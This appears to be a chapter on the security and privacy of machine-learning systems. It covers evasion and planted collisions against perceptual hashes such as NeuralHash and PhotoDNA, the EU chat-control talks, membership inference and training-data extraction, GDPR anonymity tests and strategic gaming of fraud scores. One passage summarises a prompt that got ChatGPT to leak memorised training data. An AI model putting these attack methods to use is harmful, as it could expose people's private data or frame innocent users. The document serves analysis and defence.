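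### Fingerprints that survive small changes

A hash function turns a file into a short string of bits, called a hash or fingerprint. A perceptual hash function gives similar pictures the same or nearly the same fingerprint, so it can help find copies of a known picture even after websites and messaging apps have compressed them. An ordinary (cryptographic) hash function is little use for this, because changing one pixel produces a completely different fingerprint.

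Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted Apple's function, NeuralHash, from a Mac and described how it works in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. A neural network turns the photo into 128 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. It is trained to place altered copies of a photo close together and different photos far apart. Ninety-six fixed planes divide the space, and the fingerprint records a 1 or a 0 for each plane, depending on which side the point lies. Two points that are close together lie on the same side of nearly every plane.

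If all 96 bits were random, someone would have to hash about $2^{48}$ photos, or 281 trillion, before two of them shared a fingerprint by accident. Scanners can treat fingerprints that differ in a few bits as a match. A larger tolerance flags more altered copies, but also more innocent photos.

### Apple's plan and its error rate

Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) described the system. The phone would compute the fingerprint of each photo being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and compare it with an encrypted list on the phone. It would then attach an encrypted voucher containing a low-resolution copy of the photo. Neither the phone nor Apple could determine whether a single photo matched. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account reached a threshold, initially 30 matches. A second perceptual hash function would check the low-resolution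 copies, and then a person would review them. If the reviewer confirmed that they showed child abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works with the police in the United States.

*Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review by Pinkas that Apple published, confirmed the security proofs for the cryptography. Those proofs concern the secrecy of the comparison, not whether two different photos can have the same fingerprint. To investigate that, Apple tested 100 million harmless photos against NCMEC's list, and three matched. None of about 500,000 adult pornographic pictures did. For its calculation, Apple assumed a higher rate of one false match per million photos. It called this margin two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured rate.

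The threshold does most of the work. If each of $N$ photos has a probability $p$ of a false match, and the matches are independent, the expected number of false matches is $\lambda = Np$, and the chance of at least 30 is very nearly

$P = \sum_{k=30}^{\infty} \dfrac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}$

With $p$ at one in a million, a person with 20,000 photos has a 2% chance of one false match and practically no chance of 30. Even with 5.7 million photos, where $\lambda$ is 5.7, $P$ is about 0.7 in a trillion. Apple's arithmetic is sound as long as the matches are independent.

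False matches might not be independent of each other, even if nobody attacks the system. Suppose a father takes 100 nearly identical pictures of his son on a beach, and one of them falsely matches a known abuse image. A good perceptual hash function gives the others the same fingerprint, so they match too. If Apple counted them separately, the chance of crossing the threshold would be about one in a million for each such series of photos. The research group Open Privacy also objected that outsiders know almost nothing about Apple's test photos, and that NeuralHash may not work equally well on all kinds of pictures.

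### Altering an illegal image so that it passes

An offender can try to change an illegal image so that its fingerprint no longer matches. This evasion attack uses the same kind of mathematics as the attacks on traffic signs. Struppek and colleagues tried it on 10,000 ordinary photos and changed every fingerprint, usually without a visible difference. They counted a single changed bit as success, but a scanner with some tolerance would still match such an image. When they required up to half the bits to change, they still succeeded every time, with only a slight loss of image quality. Basic edits in an ordinary image editor, which require no technical knowledge, also changed many fingerprints substantially.

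Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five other perceptual hash functions, including Facebook's PDQ. They built a list of 100,000 photos, altered 1,000 of them to avoid a match, and repeated this ten times with new samples. The attacker can see the fingerprint of any picture he submits but doesn't know how the function works, which is realistic if the function runs on his phone. More than 99.9% of the altered photos fell outside the scanner's tolerance.

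The obvious remedy is a larger tolerance. Jain and colleagues measured how many of 500,000 unrelated photos each function would then flag, and scaled the result to the 4.5 billion images that people shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017:

| Hash function | False matches a day, small tolerance | Medium tolerance | Large tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
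| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| pHash without rounding to bits | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

The estimate assumes that one image in 10,000 is illegal, or 450,000 a day. In the table's best case, about two out of three flagged photos would be innocent even if the scanner caught every illegal image. These functions are older and cruder than NeuralHash, so the figures don't measure Apple's system.

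Jain and colleagues also considered a threshold like Apple's. In their model, an offender sends 1,000 images, 100 of them illegal but altered, and another user sends 1,000 harmless ones. The two are about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because the altered images match about as rarely as harmless photos. A threshold protects innocent users from being flagged by accident, but it can't restore matches that the alterations prevent.

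### Planting a match on an innocent person

An attacker can also alter a harmless picture until its fingerprint matches an entry on the list. Struppek and colleagues used the fingerprints of 20,580 dog photos in place of the real list and tried to make each of 10,000 other photos match one of those fingerprints. They succeeded with 90.81% of them. Many of the altered photos had patches of odd colour that were hard to notice.

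Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure doesn't apply to this attack. The formula multiplies a small probability by itself 30 times because it treats the 30 matches as independent accidents. If an attacker sends a victim 30 pictures that he has made to match, and her phone saves them and uploads them to iCloud, the matches all result from his decision to attack her. He can run NeuralHash himself and send only pictures that match, so she reaches the threshold with near certainty, regardless of $p$ or the size of her library.

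To plant a false match, an attacker has to know a fingerprint on the list, and the copy of the list on the phone is encrypted. Struppek and colleagues point out that a criminal who already has illegal images could compute their fingerprints, some of which would probably be on the list. Apple's second hash function was meant to catch false matches that got past NeuralHash, and a human reviewer would reject a picture of a dog. These protections make the attack harder, and Struppek and colleagues attacked only NeuralHash, not the whole system. But a reviewer might find it harder to reject legal adult pornography at low resolution, and a large number of planted matches could overwhelm the reviewers.

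Someone who wants to ruin a particular person and has illegal images can send them to her, which is easier than any of the above. The second hash function and the reviewer will then correctly confirm that the pictures are illegal, leaving the police to work out how they got onto her phone. This threat exists without a scanner, but automatic reporting would make it more effective.

### Changing the list

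A scanner that checks photos against a list of fingerprints can search for political posters as well as child abuse images, because it computes the fingerprints the same way for both. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson and 13 other security researchers argue against scanning on people's own devices, partly because pressure to search for more kinds of content would grow and users could do little to resist it. They also describe poisoning the scanner or its list so that chosen content escapes detection.

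Struppek and colleagues describe a version of the attack that does not require changing the list. A government that receives the reports could alter pictures popular with its critics so that they match existing entries, spread them on social media and see whose accounts the system flags.

Apple's threat model accepted that a child protection organisation might supply a wrong fingerprint, by mistake or under pressure. Apple planned to use only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations in countries under different governments. It would publish a single code for the whole list so that users and auditors could check that every phone had the same list. A reviewer who saw a political poster would not report it, so a government looking for such posters would have to control the reviewers as well as the organisations. Apple also promised to refuse requests to add other material.

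This protects better against a changed list than against evasion. But most of that protection depends on how Apple chose to run the system, and a law could require another company to use one national list and send matches straight to the police.

### Apple's withdrawal and newer tests

Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism, in December 2022 according to a link to an earlier post in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed.

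In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash without altering any pictures to force a match. They hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 pairs of clearly different pictures with identical fingerprints. The first pair appeared after about 70,000 photos, not the trillions expected from random bits. They found no false matches in an equally large set of pictures without people. NeuralHash also gave different fingerprints to about two thirds of the near-identical photos in the set. Apple would have accepted some near matches, which would have reduced the misses and increased the false alarms. Apple reproduced all of the results.

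Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that more than 5% of photos would have a false match in a collection of 100 million faces. They compare every photo with every other, whereas Apple compared each photo with a fixed list, so their figure can't be compared with Apple's three in 100 million. Counting false matches per pair of photos is fairer. Their set contains 20.5 billion pairs, of which about one in 1.7 billion was a false match. At that rate, one photo in 17,000 would falsely match a list of 100,000 similar portraits, about 60 times the rate Apple assumed. If the errors were independent, a threshold of 30 matches would still keep the risk below one in a trillion for anyone with fewer than about 97,000 photos of faces.

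Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested PhotoDNA, a Microsoft function that more than 150 organisations use to find child abuse images. Across 20.5 billion pairs, it produced one false match at a strict tolerance and 32 at a looser one. It missed 24.1% of the near-identical photos at the strict setting and 17.8% at the looser one. A 2023 European Commission report gives its false positive rate as no more than one in 50 billion. They trace this figure to PhotoDNA's co-creator, who didn't explain how he arrived at it, and conclude that the real rate is many orders of magnitude higher. If the figure refers to single comparisons, the gap is much smaller. The one false match at the strict setting is too little evidence to contradict it, but the looser setting's rate of one in 640 million clearly does.

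Celebrity portraits resemble each other more than most people's photos do, and the researchers had no access to real abuse images, so neither function's error rate in scanning private photos for such images is known. The missed copies are perhaps the more serious finding, because they occurred without an attacker.

Longer fingerprints might reduce false matches, but they would reveal more about the pictures. Given only a photo's 96-bit NeuralHash fingerprint, Struppek and colleagues' program chose the correct category out of 85 in 8.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% by chance.

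### The case for scanning, and the presumption of innocence

Supporters of scanning point to the harm to children. NCMEC received more than 21 million reports of online child sexual exploitation in 2020, 28% more than the year before. Each new copy of an abuse image does the child in it further harm that cannot be undone. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, says that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. The high evasion rates show what an offender could do, but they don't refute this, because the number of reports suggests that many offenders take no precautions. That could change if scanning became universal and somebody built the evasion into an app.

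Supporters also rely on secrecy. If only the operator knows the second hash function and the list, an attacker can't prepare against them. But Microsoft never published PhotoDNA either, and leaked code now lets anyone run it. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to check that the list contains only abuse images.

Human review is the strongest answer to the risk of false accusations, but it means that strangers look at private photos, perhaps including pictures of the user's own children. Reviewers can also judge only what a picture shows, not how it got onto the phone. Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, everyone charged with a crime is presumed innocent until proven guilty. A figure like one in a trillion can undermine this presumption in court because it sounds like the chance that the defendant is innocent. It is the chance that a harmless account crosses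 the threshold by accident, and it doesn't cover planted files, whether they are genuine abuse images or harmless files made to match. An investigator should therefore find out how the pictures got onto the phone before treating a match as evidence against its owner.

Apple would also have disabled the account before any court saw the case. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that people wrongly flagged by such systems can lose access to their data for a considerable time while they appeal. Judged by the Council of Europe's variables, a false report affects few people but can harm them severely, and a later apology may not repair the harm.

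Children's rights also give reasons both for and against scanning. States have positive obligations to protect children from abuse, but children also have a right to privacy, and scanners will wrongly flag some of their private photos.

### The EU proposal in late 2026

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would have let authorities order messaging services to scan what people send. The orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, so the scanning would have had to happen on their devices. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that the European Parliament excluded encrypted messages in November 2023, and that Denmark proposed dropping the orders altogether in October 2025, when it chaired the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate.

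A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until it expired on 3 April 2026, after the Parliament refused to extend it. On 9 July, members voted 311 to 228 against bringing it back, but a new interim regulation still replaced it that month and lasts until April 2028.

By 1 December 2026, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about the other main questions on private messages. In June, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) had summed up the dispute as a choice between letting services scan all users and requiring them to scan suspects. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, in which adults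 approach children for sexual purposes. The Parliament insists on targeted searches with a judge's permission, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Ireland, which now chairs the Council, offered on 27 November to accept orders against individual users or parts of a service, but only alongside permanent voluntary scanning, according to *Chat scanning*, HeadTopics' summary of a German news report. The negotiators next met on 8 December.

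Scanning only suspects' photos would expose fewer people and make matches more trustworthy. At a false match rate of 0.02%, close to the best in Jain and colleagues' table, most flagged photos are innocent if one image in 10,000 is illegal. If a judge permits a search of suspects, and one in ten of their images is illegal, a million images yield about 100,000 illegal ones and only 180 false matches. But a targeted search can't find an offender whom nobody suspects, and *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* reports that the Council doesn't want the number of discoveries to fall below its present level.

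Extending the law to new images and grooming would require a different kind of model, a classifier that judges what a picture shows or what a conversation means. Matching against a list can't detect an image that nobody has found yet. The tests of NeuralHash and PhotoDNA don't measure how often such classifiers are wrong or how easily people can fool them.

The negotiators have also discussed "search plans", in which a service would describe its detection technology and its safeguards against errors. Germany's negotiators complained that they didn't know what the term meant. A search plan would be a good place for the kind of bespoke analysis that SHERPA recommends, including how often attacks succeed in evading detection or planting matches, and rules for who may change the list.

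### When the attacker is protecting a right

A threat model usually treats anyone who defeats the system as an adversary. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, ask researchers to talk to protesters and others who attack systems "for socially beneficial reasons". Their example is face recognition. According to the summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, people who live under an authoritarian state might wear clothing or glasses that confuse the cameras, and the state might then switch to iris scans or to recognising people by their walk.

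If a government adds a protest poster to the list of images that a photo scanner searches for, a woman who alters her copy to avoid a match is using the same technique as an offender who hides an abuse image. The offender is evading a justified investigation, but the woman is protecting her freedom of expression and her privacy, so a successful attack is the better outcome under human rights law. An analysis that lists only the operator's interests would record both cases as failures of the scanner.

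The operator can't fix the weakness for offenders and leave it in place for dissidents, because the hash function works the same way whatever the picture shows. Leaving a scanner weak to protect dissidents would also help offenders, and the state could switch to another method of surveillance, as in the face recognition example. Independent control of the list protects dissidents better, as does a rule against running a scanner without that control, since fixing such a scanner's weaknesses would only make it better at finding dissidents.

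A conventional threat model would also treat researchers who break scanners as attackers. Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted it from an iPhone. Apple said its assurances were "subject to code inspection by security researchers". Microsoft kept PhotoDNA secret, and the independent test of it used leaked code. A law that makes scanning compulsory or permanent should also protect the people who test the scanners.

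## Personal data that a trained model gives away

A trained model can leak data from its training, exposing people whose records it learned from years ago, even if they have never used it. By contrast, a photo scanner affects the people whose pictures it checks today, an email assistant leaks the messages it is reading at the time, and F-Secure's customers sent their data to the aggregator themselves.

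### Why models memorise

A model in training often lowers its loss by learning a pattern that many examples share. For example, thousands of web pages contain the word that follows "the capital of France is". But no pattern predicts the digits after "Ms Keller's mobile number is", so a model can lower its loss on that sentence only by storing the number.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reports experiments showing that rare sequences, duplicated examples, larger models and longer prompts can all increase memorisation or make memorised data easier to extract. A sequence can be both rare and duplicated. For example, if 50 copies of the same page carry Ms Keller's number, the training program has 50 chances to store it.

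A model may also need to memorise some of its training data to do as well as possible on new data. Theory and experiments both suggest this, as Carlini, Chien and colleagues note in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). If a hospital has treated only one patient with an unusual set of symptoms, a model that remembers her case will probably do better on the next such patient.

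### Was this person's record in the training set?

Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model that predicts high blood pressure from age, weight and smoking habits, and puts it online. An employer learns the same facts about a job applicant, along with her blood pressure, from a routine check-up. If he uses membership inference to find out that her record was in the training set, he knows that she is a patient of the clinic.

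The simplest version of the attack uses the model's loss, which is usually lower on examples the model has seen. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures. When half of the candidate pictures came from the training set, the attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, only 48% came from the training set, because some pictures are so easy that any model has a low loss on them.

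Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack, corrects for how easy each record is. The attacker collects data similar to the clinic's and trains many "shadow models" on random parts of it, half of them with the applicant's record and half without. He asks each one for the probability $p$ it gives to the correct answer for her, and converts it to

$\phi = \ln\dfrac{p}{1-p}$

because these values roughly follow a bell curve. He works out the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $\phi$ for each half, then asks the clinic's model about her and calculates

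$\Lambda = \dfrac{\mathcal{N}(\phi \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $\phi$. A large $\Lambda$ means that the clinic's model behaves like the models that saw her record.

For example, shadow models trained with her record might give confidences centred on 95%, and those trained without it 60%, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale in both cases. If the clinic's model gives 96%, the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is about 45, which is strong evidence that she is a patient. If a man's record is so ordinary that every shadow model gives about 96%, $\Lambda$ is about 1, and the same answer from the clinic's model is almost no evidence that he is a patient.

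Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their tests. Each small image model took six minutes to train, so training all 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. An attacker who uses only shadow models that never saw the target record can train them before choosing a target. This restriction lowered the detection rate by at most 20%.

### Why the false positive rate has to be low

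Average accuracy is a bad measure of this kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. The averages are the same, but only the first attack harms anyone. They therefore count how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-members, or even fewer. On the image classifier, the two measures rank the attacks differently:

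| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Earlier attack that targets only unusual examples | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can be too high if few of the candidates are members. Suppose an attack finds 10% of members at that rate, and 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members. It correctly flags 100 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 99,000 others, so a positive result is right about half the time. That is poor evidence against any one person, although it is much better than the 1% the attacker started with. At the stricter setting in the last row, the attack would flag 22 members and about one other person, so a positive result would be right about 96% of the time.

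High accuracy on test data doesn't protect the people in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues found it easier to identify members of one image classifier's training set than another's at low false positive rates, although the first classifier was 90% accurate on new pictures and the second only 65%.

### Recovering the text itself

Training-data extraction goes further, because the attacker doesn't need to have the record already. The attacker can generate a lot of text with a language model, then use membership inference to pick out the passages copied from its training data. Researchers used this method to recover hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some containing people's contact details.

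The best-known case involves ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to answer as an assistant. In that role it rarely repeated its training data, but the assistant training hadn't removed the text it had memorised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes a prompt that made ChatGPT drop the assistant style, after which it copied a small share of its output from the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) puts the rate of copying at 150 times that of normal use.

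*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that further training on new data can make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier, such as pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research that reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models whose parameters anyone can download.

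These results concern books and newspaper articles. Many websites quote a famous book, but a private address may appear on only one page, so an attacker will probably recover much less about an ordinary person. Outsiders can't easily check this. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) calls it infeasible to get the exact pretraining data of existing large models of the kind it studies, so its experiments fine-tuned models on known text and extracted that instead. Membership inference is also harder on large models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the standard test is often impractical because it requires training too many models.

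Searching a model's output for exact copies of its training data isn't enough either. According to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), information may still be recoverable when a developer blocks exact reproduction, and how much a model memorises word for word doesn't necessarily predict what people can learn by asking it ordinary questions. A hospital that searches only for copies of its letters could fail to notice that its model correctly answers "What is Ms Keller being treated for?"

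### Models fine-tuned on sensitive records

The risk is higher when an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own files. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on preventing such leaks, cites studies in which fine-tuned models leaked personal information at higher rates than GPT-2 and ChatGPT did in earlier attacks. Federated training doesn't solve the problem, because the parameters participants share contain the memorised values.

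The paper also reports a 2026 audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues. The attack barely beat chance on average, but it inferred membership in the training data almost perfectly for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups. This fits the reason models memorise, since an unusual scan adds more information than one that resembles thousands of others. Language may matter in a similar way. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites evidence that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less text.

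### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, separate from the right to private life, and its main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers information about identifiable people, but not anonymous information. People therefore have rights over a trained model, and a company needs a legal basis to use it, only if the model is not anonymous.

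The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that models contain no personal data, because training turns it into abstract probabilities, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, took a different view in December 2024. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it wrote that parameters may retain the original information even though they look nothing like it, so authorities have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for any person in the training data:

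- that somebody could extract that person's data from the model directly, and
- that somebody could obtain it from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident.

The authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the cost and time involved. The words "any person" matter as much in the EDPB's test as the low false positive rate in Carlini and colleagues' tests. The models that Knolle and colleagues audited would look safe on average but probably fail the EDPB's test because of a few patients.

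Whether a model still contains personal data can also determine what happens to it if the developer trained it unlawfully on people's data. If the developer can show that the model is now anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. If personal data remains, a data protection authority may decide otherwise, and a company that uses another developer's model should have checked how that developer trained it.

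A company that claims its model is anonymous has to document its threat model, its risk assessment and its tests, including who ran the tests and what they found. If a data protection authority can't confirm the claim from this evidence, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, explains how to do the testing in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It lists signs that a model may have memorised personal data and applies them to three examples, all of which need an attack test:

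| Model | Why it needs a test |
|---|---|
| A language model trained on web text | Varied sources, no attempt to anonymise them, and the model generates similar text |
| A model that predicts lung cancer from pollution, medical history and habits | Few patients come from certain areas, so their records are rare |
| A model that recognises household appliances from energy use | Few homes have a certain appliance, and the model has many parameters |

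The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital trains a language model on public text, then fine-tunes it on patients' reports after replacing the patients' names with codes. Simple questions get the model to reveal personal data from the public text. The hospital may stop testing there, but it then has to assume that people can extract the medical reports just as easily. If it continues, it may be able to show that the reports are harder to extract, which would affect the safeguards it needs.

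A company can also put a leaky model inside a system that limits access and filters the answers. The CNIL accepts that this may take the use of the system outside the GDPR, but only after the whole system has been tested against attacks.

### Differential privacy

The main protection limits how much any one record can influence the model. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Let $M(D)$ be the model that results from a data set $D$, and let $D'$ be the same data set without one record. Training is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

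$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The number $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, including Ms Keller's record makes no result more than about 1.1 times as likely. At 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 8 it is nearly 3,000.

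It follows that no membership attack, including one that nobody has invented yet, can do better than

$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 keeps detection below about 0.27%. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 gives a limit of nearly 300%, which does not restrict detection because the rate cannot exceed 100%. A company that advertises differential privacy without stating its $\varepsilon$ therefore tells its customers very little about how well their data is protected.

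The protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers single records or all of a person's records. If it covers single records and a patient has 50 of them, her $\varepsilon$ is up to 50 times larger. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per record can then become as much as 5 for her, which raises the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ from 1.1 to about 150.

Differentially private training calculates how each record would change the model's parameters, cuts back any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Both the limit and the noise reduce accuracy, most of all for small groups. Suppose each patient can change a parameter by at most one unit in a training step and the noise is typically about 20 units. The noise is then 0.2% of the largest change that 10,000 patients with a common condition can make together, but 40% of the largest change that 50 patients with a rare one can make.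 The size limit also tends to affect unusual records most, because they would change the model most.

The patients whom Knolle and colleagues' audit found most exposed are therefore likely to get the worst predictions from a private model. A hospital should measure accuracy separately for small groups at several values of $\varepsilon$ before choosing one. If a group loses too much accuracy, it may be better to leave rare records out of the training data and tell doctors that the model doesn't cover those patients.

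Developers can also use less demanding protections, such as removing duplicates from the training data, which can substantially reduce extraction according to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They can also collect less data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest skipping websites that typically contain certain kinds of personal data, filtering what remains and replacing some real data with synthetic data. None of these measures gives a guarantee like the one above.

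### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack sets a lower limit on how much a model leaks, but a failed attack sets no upper limit. Carlini and colleagues found 2.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.001%, which in effect showed that the classifier's $\varepsilon$ was at least $\ln(2{,}200)$, or about 7.7, if $\delta$ is negligible. The attack that used only the loss found almost nobody at that rate on the same kind of model, so a regulator who had seen only that test might have called the model private.

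The EDPB therefore writes that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The number of people tested also limits the evidence. If a hospital tries an attack on 3,000 randomly chosen patients and identifies none, the $3/n$ rule from the bank's tests still allows for a success rate of nearly 0.1%, or nearly 200 people if the hospital has 200,000 patients. Testers should therefore start with the most unusual records.

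The law doesn't require proof that extraction is impossible. An attacker with the applicant's details and a day of computing could plausibly attack the clinic's small model, but few people could train hundreds of large language models to find out whether one letter was in the training set. Failed attacks are good evidence of anonymity when there is also a reason to expect them to fail. For example, a blood pressure formula with ten parameters, fitted to 100,000 patients, has almost no room to store anyone's record. Differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ is another reason. If a large model is fine-tuned on medical letters without differential privacy, failed attacks alone seem too weak to support a claim of anonymity.

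The CNIL tells developers to repeat their analysis of whether personal data can be extracted from a model as techniques improve, because the answer can change. If somebody later extracts personal data, the developer may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours and, if the risk to people is high, also tell those affected. A developer that did a proper analysis and couldn't have foreseen the new technique may not be at fault, but the CNIL can still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

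### Decisions since the EDPB's opinion

In September 2025, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for a recipient without it (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) included this principle in its draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation*, the draft requires the likelihood of identification to be "insignificant in reality" and says AI is expected to make identification cheaper and faster. A model might then be anonymous for a shop that only uses it through a website, but personal data for the developer that has the training records. However, Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* notes that a supplier working on a client's instructions must treat data as personal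 if the client can identify people. A cloud company that runs a model for a hospital on those terms couldn't call the model anonymous just because the company has no patient list.

Mondaq reports that in a copyright case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court treated memorised text as a lasting copy inside the model and held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. DWF (2025) contrasts this ruling with a British decision in a case between Getty Images and Stability AI. Neither ruling settles the data protection question, but the Munich court's reasoning makes it harder to argue that a model stores nothing.

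Enforcement has been limited. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a 15 million euro fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The authority also fined the health data company IQVIA 7 million euros for wrongly treating data as anonymous (Hennis, *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, 2026), but that case concerned a data set, not a model. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the large technology companies, mostly gives advice. It dealt with about 180 AI products from 2021 to 2025, 95% of which launched without delay (The Legal 500, *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report*, 2026).

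### Erasing a person from a model

Under the GDPR, people can ask to see the data an organisation holds about them, object to its use and, in certain circumstances, have it erased. These rights don't apply to anonymous models. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* states that people must be able to exercise them for models that aren't anonymous, although a developer usually can't find one person's data in the parameters without further information from that person.

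Ms Keller would struggle to show that a model has memorised her data. She doesn't have the training set or the computers to train shadow models, and a positive membership test may be right only half the time. The developer can search its training data for her name and test whether the model reproduces the records that turn up. To do this, it needs to keep the data, which is itself a privacy risk.

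Deleting a person's record from the training set doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Retraining without the record does, but a developer can't retrain a large model for every deletion request. The developer can collect requests until the next version and meanwhile filter the person's details out of the model's answers. This requires keeping a list of the details to block, and anyone who obtains the model without the filter can still try to extract them.

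People also need to know how to exercise their data protection rights. In November 2026, TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) summarised a review of ten large developers by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. The review found vague statements, such as that training data "may incidentally include personal data", and unclear information about how people could exercise their rights. All ten developers have made or promised improvements.

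## Welfare fraud scores and the case for keeping them secret

Governments that score people on benefits for their risk of fraud could usually explain the scores, but many refuse on security grounds. They argue that people who knew the inputs could change them and escape investigation. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used this argument when it declined to publish its trials of a model that looks for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. The department told a member of Parliament that fraudsters could use the results, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*.

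### When it pays to change an input

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this problem as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which accepts people (+1) or rejects them (−1). A player called Contestant has features $x$ and may change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. He chooses

$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y\,[\,f(y) - c(x,y)\,]$

Going from rejection to acceptance raises $f$ by 2, so he changes his features only if a change that would get him accepted costs less than 2. The units are arbitrary, but in practice people change an input when they gain more from the change than it costs them.

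Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that prefers children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Suppose each book costs 0.02 and admission is worth 2 to a family. If the school requires 100 books, a family with one book can buy the other 99 for 1.98, so almost everyone gets in and the number of books no longer predicts who will do well. If the school expects this and requires 200 books, only families that already own more than 100 will find it worth buying the rest. The school then admits nearly the same families as it would have if nobody had gamed the 100-book rule, but some of them have had to buy 99 books they didn't want.

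*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduces Hardt and colleagues' experimental setting and reports that an ordinary classifier was right 81% of the time when nobody changed their features and about 54% when people did. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained to account for such changes was right about 80% of the time. The experiment assumes that people know the classifier and respond to it perfectly, so 54% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a benefits office.

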